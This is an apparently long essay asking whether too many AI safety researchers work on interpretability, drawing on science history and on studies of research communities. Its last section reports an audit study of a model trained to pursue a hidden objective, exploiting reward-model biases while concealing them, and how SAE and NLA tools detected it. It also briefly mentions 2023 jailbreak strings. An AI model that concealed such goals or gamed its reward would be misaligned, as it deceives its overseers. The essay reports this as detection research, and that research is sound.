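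In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach tissue. He and Barry Marshall, a junior doctor, identified *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a conference with a 90% acceptance rate rejected their first paper, and Greek authorities had earlier fined a physician named Lykoudis for treating ulcers with antibiotics. But the resistance didn't last long. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) conference recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize.

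Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether Palmer's study could have had the effect attributed to it. They searched a medical database for English-language papers published from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers, and analysed the text of 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" or a related term appeared in 145. So researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published his study.

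They had several reasons. Two earlier researchers had each blamed a particular microbe, and others couldn't reproduce their results. One of the two, Edward Rosenow, thought that infections in the teeth and tonsils spread to the stomach, and advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. The surgery was dangerous, and many people with such infections were healthy. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could cause ulcers by itself. In 1943 he introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

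The search covered mostly American papers, and citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many people Palmer influenced. He may still have discouraged somebody from returning to the theory.

Whether it was reasonable to drop the bacterial theory is disputed. *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (Šešelja and Straßer, 2014) argues that it still deserved work in the 1950s. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer even cited their paper. Supporters could also have answered the other main objections, including the claim that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid.

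Both sides may be right. A typical doctor in 1950 had good reason to prefer the acid theory, which had produced a treatment that worked. But a few laboratories could have kept looking for bacteria at little cost, and almost none did. Meanwhile, surgeons operated on patients whom antibiotics could have cured. The same infection accounts for roughly 80% of cases of the main type of stomach cancer, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons*, a 2026 review.

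This history weakens the case for restricting communication among scientists. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement example will be easy to find, because a result that spreads widely also reaches more people who could notice its flaws. When scientists reject a good theory too early, some people usually keep defending it and the theory remains controversial.

### Cancer genes and the standardized package

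Before the mid-1970s, cancer researchers studied hormones, chemicals, radiation, viruses and the immune system. Ten years later, many of them were studying oncogenes, which are altered versions of normal genes that can make a cell cancerous. The sociologist Fujimura (1988) traced this change through interviews and laboratory visits in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*. The NIH spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since the NIH had no category for oncogenes before 1983. But its funding for the broader field of genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

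Fujimura attributed the speed of the change to a "standardized package" of theory and tools. The theory gave researchers particular genes to examine and a way to interpret the results. The tools, recombinant DNA technologies, let them copy, read and move those genes by following routine steps.

The theory and the tools would each have been less attractive alone. Most laboratories could not have worked on the theory without the tools, and they needed the theory to choose which of thousands of genes to study.

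Standardization made the tools easy to adopt. Separating pieces of DNA had once taken "golden hands", but commercial equipment made it routine. A manual of laboratory recipes came out in 1982. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its DNA probes, the short sequences used to find a gene, that a technician worked full time sending them out. Eventually the laboratory gave its stocks to a non-profit supplier, which charged only for maintenance and shipping. Shared tools may have helped interpretability grow in a similar way.

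Each group had its own reasons to join:

- Tumour virologists needed a new direction. Critics had attacked their programme, which cost almost $1 billion, for showing little about human cancer.
- Molecular biologists gained a way into a large and well-funded field.
- The director of the National Cancer Institute, Vincent DeVita, found oncogenes easy to explain to Congress. He told Fujimura that if he tried to explain molecular genetics, the members would fall asleep.
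- Students could expect quick results, publications and jobs. One switched from immunology after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it."

Fujimura concluded that by 1984 people were joining the bandwagon mainly because so many others had. The journal *Science* described the evidence that oncogenes caused human cancer as growing quickly but "still circumstantial". Other research had already lost funding. DeVita said his institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years, for scientific reasons. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York, shifted from immunology to molecular biology and replaced its leaders accordingly.

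The bandwagon still produced useful results. By 2003, researchers had a detailed genetic account of cancer, which Bishop had helped to develop and summarised in *What Causes Cancer*. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the product of one oncogene, turned a fatal form of leukaemia into a condition that most patients live with for years. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose. Most solid tumours have been much harder to treat this way, so the research did not produce the single cure that some supporters hoped for.

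This success doesn't show that the division of effort was right. Immunology, which Sloan-Kettering had moved away from, later produced drugs that release the immune system's brakes and help some patients for whom other treatments had failed. Their discoverers won a Nobel Prize in 2018. Nobody knows whether those drugs would have come sooner if immunology had kept more of its money in the 1980s.

Fujimura set out to explain why people joined, without judging whether they should have. This frustrated a reviewer of her later book on the subject. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* calls the book "bloodless" because it leaves out patients and takes no moral view of how some research becomes a priority.

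### The amyloid hypothesis

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta in their brains. In 1992 the geneticists John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease, and that the other damage follows from it. If so, preventing or clearing the build-up should help.

The genetic evidence was strong. Some families with unusually early Alzheimer's have mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of that gene and usually develop amyloid clumps by middle age. The main difficulty was that many old people have plenty of amyloid and no dementia.

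Drug companies spent billions of dollars on the idea, and for two decades nearly every drug based on it failed. Two prominent antibodies against amyloid, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, did not work in large trials that ended in 2012 and 2016. Several drugs that reduced amyloid production made patients' thinking slightly worse.

Critics say that the amyloid hypothesis also held back research on rival explanations. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the health news site STAT, many of whom worked on other explanations, such as infection and inflammation. They described rejected papers, refused grants and investors who would fund only amyloid work. Their accounts agree, but scientists often blame the reviewers when their proposals fail, and no rival explanation had genetic support as strong as amyloid's. The interviews also don't show that the rival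 ideas would have worked.

In 2022 and 2023, two antibodies finally slowed Alzheimer's in large trials. In the lecanemab trial, about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of severity, the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. Donanemab slowed decline by 35% on a different scale, in patients whose disease was less advanced by another biological measure. Brain scans showed swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but a few died.

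By 2026, people were describing these results in opposite ways. Medical Daily's *Alzheimer's Treatment Is Entering a New Era* (2026) leads with the 27–35% figures. Cassella's *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes* (2026) reports a similarly positive verdict from that year's World Alzheimer Report, though it calls the slowing modest. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, were much harsher. They combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants and judged the effects of anti-amyloid antibodies on thinking and dementia severity to be "trivial" at 18 months, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*.

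Pooling explains part of the disagreement. The two main trials of lecanemab and donanemab together enrolled only about 3,500 people, so most of the 20,342 were probably in trials of other antibodies, including ones that had already failed. An average over all of them is a poor guide to the two that did better. But even lecanemab's own result is small. The drug slowed decline by 27%, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether a patient or a relative would notice it.

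The long-term evidence is also disputed. In November 2026 *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben*, in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, reported that lecanemab's benefits may last for five years. But the main trial's placebo comparison ended after 18 months, so longer comparisons are less reliable. The same month, Simons's *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drugs Are a Bust* reported on a study that cast doubt on whether removing amyloid makes a meaningful long-term difference. Simons writes for a site that campaigns against the overuse of psychiatric drugs.

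Amyloid therefore seems to contribute to the disease, but removing it from people who already have symptoms helps only a little. This is a problem for both sides of the argument about over-investment, because ending amyloid research after the failure in 2016 would have freed a great deal of money for other ideas but also stopped the first drugs that slowed the disease. The field has since broadened, and Medical Daily counts 158 candidate drugs in 192 trials in 2026.

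### Neural networks

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Newspapers and the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected a great deal from it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what such networks could do. For example, a perceptron with one adjustable layer, whose detectors each cover only part of an image, can't tell whether the image contains an odd or even number of dots.

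The proofs in *Perceptrons* were correct. Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but at the time nobody had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would not help. Most AI researchers and funders preferred symbolic methods, in which people write explicit rules for a computer to follow. Some had already switched to them before the book appeared.

A minority carried on, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and interest revived. It faded again in the late 1990s, when many researchers turned to methods that were easier to train and better understood mathematically. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small group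 led by Hinton that kept working on neural networks.

In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, and the next best entry's was 26.2%. Within a few years almost everyone in the field had switched to neural networks, and today's language models descend from them.

It is hard to say how much harm the neglect of neural networks did, though people often tell this story as a warning against abandoning unpopular ideas. The network of 2012 learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran on two fast graphics processors. Neither the photographs nor the processors existed in 1975, so ten times as many researchers might have achieved little more then. By contrast, doctors who wanted to test the bacterial theory of ulcers in the 1950s already had the silver stain and the antibiotics. Neglecting an approach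 does more harm when everything needed to test it is already available.

### What happens when a star scientist dies?

Individual histories can't show how often prestige holds a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measures one part of this. Its title alludes to the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that new truths win because their opponents die. The paper covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61, and tracks what happened to the subjects they had worked on.

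They defined each subfield as the set of papers whose wording and subject labels were similar to those of one of the star's recent papers. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars had not died. If publication fell by 5% in the comparison group and rose by 3% in the subfields that had lost a star, they would attribute the difference of 8 percentage points to the death. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, which makes the comparison more convincing.

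After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. This increase grew over time and offset the collaborators' decline within five years. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but they used more recent ideas and rarely built on the star's own work.

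The stars don't seem to have kept these people out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. The increase was largest where the star had been especially accomplished, which fits that explanation. It was smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions or received much of the funding, though not all of these differences were statistically reliable.

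So prestige can draw followers into a subject, but it can also keep out newcomers with good ideas. The study doesn't show that science as a whole gained from the change, though. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The stars had also made large contributions before their subfields began to lose momentum. The findings come from the life sciences, where researchers work in many small and partly separate subfields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the findings to fields with a different structure.

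### Do findings from centralised communities hold up?

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene with a large set of automated experiments unconnected to the original papers. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction. By this measure, 56% of the claims replicated, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

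They then took 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and consistent effects in the automated experiments. They called a community centralised if a few researchers had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised. For example, if a claim from one of the least centralised communities had a 75% chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), a claim from one of the most centralised would have a 52% chance (odds of about 1.1 to 1).

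Agreement among overlapping teams was especially uninformative. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author, compared with 88.9% if they didn't. Claims that a centralised community had studied many times were about as likely to replicate as claims that had appeared in a single paper.

In *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned whether decentralisation caused the better results. Outside laboratories may prefer to work on claims that already look solid, leaving the weak ones to the laboratories that first published them. Evans replied that outsiders can't know in advance which claims are right, and that laboratories are more likely to withhold results that contradict their own earlier papers. Danchev added that if weak claims were left to the original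 laboratories, those laboratories should sometimes publish conflicting results about them, and they almost never did. He accepted that the findings show an association but don't establish a cause.

A large field can be decentralised. Five hundred people in fifty independent groups, using different methods, would score better on this measure than twenty people who all write papers with the same senior researcher. The study is therefore evidence about how far to trust a field's findings, but not directly about how many people should work in the field.

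### The bandwagons nobody remembers

Stomach ulcers and neural networks became famous examples because most experts turned out to be wrong about them. When a community backs an approach that works, people usually call the result progress and don't ask whether it was a bandwagon. A list of memorable cases therefore exaggerates how often concentration fails.

Suppose 100 fields each put most of their effort into one approach, and 20 of them chose badly. Historians write about 15 of those 20, but only 8 of the 80 that chose well. Someone who read all the histories would find that 15 of 23 fields, or 65%, had chosen badly, when the true figure for all 100 fields was 20%.

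Some successes look like bandwagons, including oncogene research and the neural network boom after 2012. The Human Genome Project concentrated research deliberately. From 1990 to 2003, governments and charities spent about $2.7 billion to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Some biologists had feared that it would take money from smaller, more original projects. The project finished ahead of schedule, and laboratories all over the world now depend on the result. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that projects like this one need some centralisation by design.

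The Human Genome Project had advantages that most research lacks. Everyone agreed on the goal, and anyone could measure progress by counting how much of the sequence was finished. It also gained a competitor in 1998, when a private company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome by a faster method that the public project had rejected as too unreliable. The public teams sped up in response.

The records also leave out correct theories that scientists abandoned and never revisited, because historians can't tell that dropping them was a mistake. Radomski and colleagues call premature abandonment rare and name only ulcers, continental drift and Mendel's genetics as prominent cases, but in each case somebody later revived the theory. Scientists have also rightly dropped many theories that hardly anyone now remembers, including Rosenow's idea that infected teeth cause ulcers.

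For these reasons, we can't use the histories to estimate the probability that interpretability, or any other popular field, has too many people. The two statistical studies are less prone to this bias, because the researchers chose their cases by rules that didn't depend on how famous the outcome was. A similar study of bandwagons would pick every field that grew quickly in, say, 1990, match each with a field that didn't, and follow them all for 30 years.

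The histories are more useful as counterexamples. Many people joined oncogene research for money and jobs while the evidence was still circumstantial, but the field succeeded, so an approach can be good even when people join it for poor reasons. The acid theory of ulcers had a treatment that worked for decades, so practical success doesn't prove that no one should work on a rival theory.

The amyloid case also shows that measures of progress can mislead. Companies learned to remove amyloid from the brain very effectively, but it took large trials that measured memory and daily life to show that patients had improved far less than their scans.

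## Why did interpretability grow so fast?

In 2020 only a handful of people worked on mechanistic interpretability. By July 2025 hundreds did, according to Wiblin. But safety research as a whole grew just as quickly. In the preprint searches described earlier, interpretability papers increased about 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, and all safety papers about 11-fold. Interpretability's growth therefore needs little explanation beyond the growth of safety research. It is harder to explain why so many new safety researchers chose interpretability over other agendas.

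Researchers may have started working on interpretability because the early results were good, because they were following admired people and companies, or because the work was easy to start and to publish. All three could be true at once, but only the first would make the field's popularity a sign of its value.

### From image models to language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount the field's history in *Mechanistic?*. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of posts that he and other OpenAI researchers published about image-recognition models between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, most interpretability research on such models produced maps of the pixels that had influenced an answer, and researchers had begun to doubt these maps. Olah wanted a name to distinguish his work, which traced how neurons and their connections carried out a computation.

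Some of the group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They compared their task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They published an account of induction heads in 2022 and reported promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle text, had been looking inside language models since at least 2016, before alignment researchers took up the work. They had trained probes, studied single neurons and mapped which words a model attended to. In 2018 they started a workshop that immediately became one of the most popular at their conferences. Olah's approach was new for image models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe consider applying it to language models a direct continuation of NLP research. Both come from NLP, so they may be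 quicker than others to see the resemblance.

The two communities hardly knew about each other. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. When the newcomers started publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing existing tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar account of the clash.

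Many NLP researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic, so some of the field's growth is relabelling, though nobody knows how much. Barez and colleagues describe scattered communities coming together under the term, whereas *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that academics have not widely adopted it.

### What the early results showed

Researchers had good reason to expect progress, because they can record all of a neural network's activity and rerun it under identical conditions, which neuroscientists can't do with a living brain. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of activation patching. A researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replaces the activity in one part of the model with that part's activity from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part helps to supply the fact.

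The discovery of induction heads showed that interpretability research could explain a real ability of a language model. Earlier studies had described what single components did, but this work explained how two of them worked together. Even NLP researchers found it exciting.

Results like these were evidence that people could explain some of what happens inside a model, but in the early years there was almost no evidence on whether the explanations would make AI safer. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) wrote that detecting deception was the main reason people gave for the research, yet as far as he knew it had taught them nothing about deception. If a company discovered a deceptive model, he expected that ordinary prompting would have contributed more to the discovery than interpretability. He also repeated researcher Stephen Casper's point that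 no developer was publicly known to use an interpretability technique in a leading commercial model. People who joined before 2023 were therefore betting that useful applications would come later. That may have been a good bet, but the same could be said of betting on other young agendas.

Some early findings also turned out to be weaker than they looked. In 2022 a method called ROME appeared to edit a model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, as though the stored fact had changed. Nanda told Wiblin that the method had probably left the old fact in place and added a much stronger one that overrode it. When a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer "Rome". Nanda still thinks highly of the ROME paper. One of his own papers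 needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he isn't entirely sure the second follow-up is right.

Segerie suspected that people in AI safety judged interpretability too favorably. In 2023 researchers defeated the safeguards of leading models with strings of text they had found without interpreting the models' internals. He thought the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had produced the same attack. This is a guess, but he could point to the excitement over explanations of very small models on hand-picked tasks.

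### Did people follow famous names?

If prestige matters, similar results should attract more followers when they come from a famous laboratory. Sparse autoencoders offer an approximate test. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to Anthropic's 2023 paper, all from 2024, and observe that the community often focuses on work from Anthropic. NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since 2018 without prompting a similar response. However, language models had become far more capable by 2023, and Anthropic's results may have been better. The comparison suggests that prestige helped, but it doesn't show how much.

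Credit also went to the people newcomers were most likely to hear about. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Several tutorials begin their history in 2021 or 2022, so a student who relies on them may never learn about the earlier NLP research. Rubin and Schneider's simulated scientists misassigned credit in the same way.

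In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can influence the order in which things get built. Because he is the head of a leading company, his support for the field may persuade people who have read none of the research.

Mentoring gives a few people a more direct influence. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda reported that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS, and that seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. On MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, one mentor lists shared "research taste" among the criteria for selecting applicants. Choosing students who like the same questions makes sense, but it also means that the next generation of researchers will tend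 to share their mentors' view of what matters.

Former scholars seem to value the contacts they made through MATS. In an alumni survey described in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, respondents most often said the programme gave them professional connections and a stronger CV, and mentioned new skills less often. The survey covers all of MATS, not just interpretability, and people who did well were probably more likely to answer.

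MATS also announced, in its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, that it would shift its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance". For summer 2024 it planned for 35% of its scholars' research to be on interpretability, 27% on oversight and control, and 17% on evaluations and demonstrations. Interpretability was still the most popular choice among applicants and potential mentors. MATS was restraining this demand by then, so the applicants had become interested in interpretability before they joined the programme.

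Status on the forums may have helped interpretability grow. Nobody seems to have checked whether interpretability posts got more attention there than equally good posts on other agendas.

### An easy field to enter

Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, called interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers. He reported that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced training course, were on interpretability. Weekend research contests run by Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants when the subject was interpretability. At the last three training camps his organisation had held, all the students started out interested in it.

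He also said that he had chosen interpretability himself without asking many questions, while looking for a way to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning. He later regretted sending so many students the same way.

Interpretability has good tutorials and small computing bills, as mentioned earlier, and beginners also need little specialised knowledge. Nanda told Wiblin that they can manage with the basics of linear algebra, probability and a few other subjects, and he recommends starting with two-week projects. Researchers can also share tools that are expensive to make. Nanda's team needed about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to produce a set of sparse autoencoders for one family of models. Once such a set exists, other people can run experiments with it at little cost, much as cancer researchers did with shared DNA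 probes.

*The Field of AI Alignment* compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park. An approach can attract people because it lets them finish projects, even if the most important problems lie elsewhere. But convenience can also be a good reason to choose an approach, and it is a problem only if people mistake it for importance. A student may do more good in interpretability than in theory if she can finish three useful interpretability projects in the time she would spend on theory without making progress.

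### What companies gain

The forum post that compared interpretability with rockets suggested that AI companies might fund interpretability because it could improve their models, just as governments funded space exploration partly because the same technology could carry warheads.

Delaney and colleagues examined what companies stand to gain from each kind of safety research, and found mixed incentives for interpretability:

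- **Reputation.** Most customers won't notice progress in interpretability, but skilled engineers will, which helps with hiring.
- **Regulation.** Some governments may require companies to explain their systems' decisions. A company that understands its models would cope better with such rules. It might also fear that progress in interpretability would bring the rules in sooner.
- **Usefulness.** Understanding models better should make it easier to improve them, but nobody can say in advance which improvements will follow.

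Human feedback has a much stronger commercial case than interpretability because it made chatbots more helpful almost at once, and the companies published more papers on it. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that the interpretability papers may reflect one company's history and values more than incentives that all companies share. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their corrected count for the category is 19.

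Several people who replied to the rocket post doubted that commercial motives explained much. One thought such motives accounted for only a small fraction of the field's popularity, and gave more weight to its well-defined projects and quick feedback. The same person knew of no major advance in AI capabilities that had depended on interpretability. Another objected that Olah's work had probably influenced the way many developers think about neural networks, even if no one could trace the effect. But a company can't keep a benefit like that to itself, so it has little reason to pay for it.

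A third reply attributed the commercial pull to researchers' career prospects. Interpretability teaches skills that well-paid engineering jobs also require, so a student who tries it and later leaves loses little. This would draw people in even if no company expected to profit from the research. The post's author agreed with another reader that the field's accessibility explained much of its growth, and said it might be the main cause.

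### Were the conditions right for premature agreement?

In the bandit models, communities tend to settle too early on a worse approach when several conditions hold together. Interpretability meets some of them.

| Condition | Where it fits | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Early results say little about which approach works best | Explaining a small model doesn't show that anyone is safer | Researchers can now test some tools against rival methods |
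| Few people produce results | A handful did in 2020 | Hundreds did by 2025 |
| News reaches everyone quickly | The newcomers shared forums and chat groups | NLP researchers read and published elsewhere |
| Nobody pays people to test alternatives | One philanthropic funder is far ahead of the others | That funder and MATS both support other agendas |
| People start with weak beliefs | Many newcomers had no background in machine learning | NLP researchers had years of experience |

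The quick feedback that Nanda and others get is easy to confuse with good feedback. An interpretability researcher can often learn within hours whether changing a component alters a model's answer, but it may take years to find out whether the project makes a dangerous model easier to catch. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how researchers can make progress "without fooling ourselves" and recommends tying each project to an objective task that stands in for the real goal. This advice implies that some researchers don't already have such a check.

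The two communities were developing similar methods and mostly duplicated each other's work, so their separation did less to keep different approaches alive than it should have. A reader of *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* praised the post for showing how safety researchers neglect outside literature, and thought this neglect had probably led them to repeat work and choose worse directions.

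Philanthropic funding is highly concentrated. In the count of papers at three machine-learning conferences, Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 safety papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. If Open Philanthropy's staff overrated an agenda, few other philanthropists could make up for the mistake. But a dominant funder can also protect variety by paying for unpopular work, as Open Philanthropy did with its broad call for proposals. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. The paper counts don't show whether mechanistic interpretability received more than its share.

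Most of the recent growth has also come from people these funders and programmes may never have reached. Five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences in 2019 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, but most of the recent ones in the earlier count have none. MATS places and philanthropic grants therefore probably can't directly account for most of the new papers. These figures cover all safety research, so interpretability might differ. Academics can also imitate Anthropic without being funded to do so, but many of them would have had practical reasons to choose interpretability anyway, since the work suits small budgets and academic publishing.

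These conditions make a mistake more likely but don't show that one occurred. In the models, a community that agrees too early abandons the alternatives altogether. Most alignment researchers work on something other than interpretability, so at worst the field has moved only partway toward that outcome.

### What researchers say about their reasons

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking interpretability researchers why they chose the field. The available accounts come from a few prominent people, most of whom have a view about whether the field is too big.

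Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or even from outside machine learning. They often came because of arguments that language models threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Barez and colleagues also name safety as a common motive, along with curiosity about how a complicated system works. Concern about safety can explain why someone enters alignment research, but not why they prefer interpretability to AI control, which has the same aim. Curiosity and convenience help explain that choice.

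Convenience has the best support of the three explanations. Nanda and Segerie disagree about how much interpretability can achieve, but both describe the field as unusually attractive to beginners. Convenience could also explain why academics with no ties to safety organisations joined. Prestige seems to have had more influence on what people did after joining, such as which methods they used and whose work they cited. The early results gave people reason to think the research could succeed, but little reason to rank it above the other agendas.

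This ranking could easily be wrong, because the explanations overlap. Good tutorials exist partly because admired researchers wrote them, and those researchers may have entered the field because the early results impressed them. MATS already records which subjects its applicants prefer, and has data on 1,331 applicants from 2024 alone. It could also ask them which results they had read before choosing, who had advised them, and what else they had considered.

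## What has interpretability contributed to AI safety?

By the end of 2026, interpretability had some of the safety applications that early entrants to the field had hoped for. Developers were using it to audit models before release, monitor them after deployment and investigate incidents. But a probe that detects cheating adds nothing if reading the model's answers would have revealed it too, so the value of each use depends on what simpler methods can do.

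### The search for a hidden objective

The hidden-goal study that Nanda described comes closest to a controlled test. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks had four teams investigate a version of the model Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how such a model learned its objective. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

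Three of the four teams found the model's objective, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Because the three teams could also search the data for suspicious documents, their success doesn't show how much access to the internals helped.

Later experiments that used AI agents as auditors suggest that much of the success came from the data. Agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

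### Turning activations into text

They tried a newer tool on the same problem. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models made from copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first for descriptions that let the second rebuild them accurately, and the researchers score the result as

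1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means a perfect copy. Both models are first trained on ordinary summaries, which raises the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 and helps keep the descriptions readable. The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can help rebuild activations even if it is false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such false claims were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text. They have no such record of what a model was thinking,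 so they use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then test those in other ways.

In the new audit, an AI agent could always talk to the model. The researchers varied the agent's other tools and how much of the training data it could search.

| Data the agent could search | Without internal tools | Adding an SAE | Adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | No reliable gain | Could find the cause |
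| Initial training text, including the invented documents | Did well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| All training data | Did worse than with the initial text alone | No reliable gain | Did better |

Agents did worse with all the data because they expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. Agents with only the initial text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. A plain text search was enough when the agent looked in the right place. The NLA helped when the agent had no data or was searching the wrong part of it. The no-data case matters most for models whose developers publish the weights but keep the training data private.

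The result has some weaknesses. NLAs helped agents find the common cause but didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer could miss the problem. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but favoured the NLA. Finally, the invented documents named the flaw, so a description could repeat that name, but a flaw that arose by accident might not have one.

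Anthropic also used NLAs to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect faulty training examples, and found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer in the original language. An engineer who thought to check the data for mismatched languages could have found these examples without NLAs.

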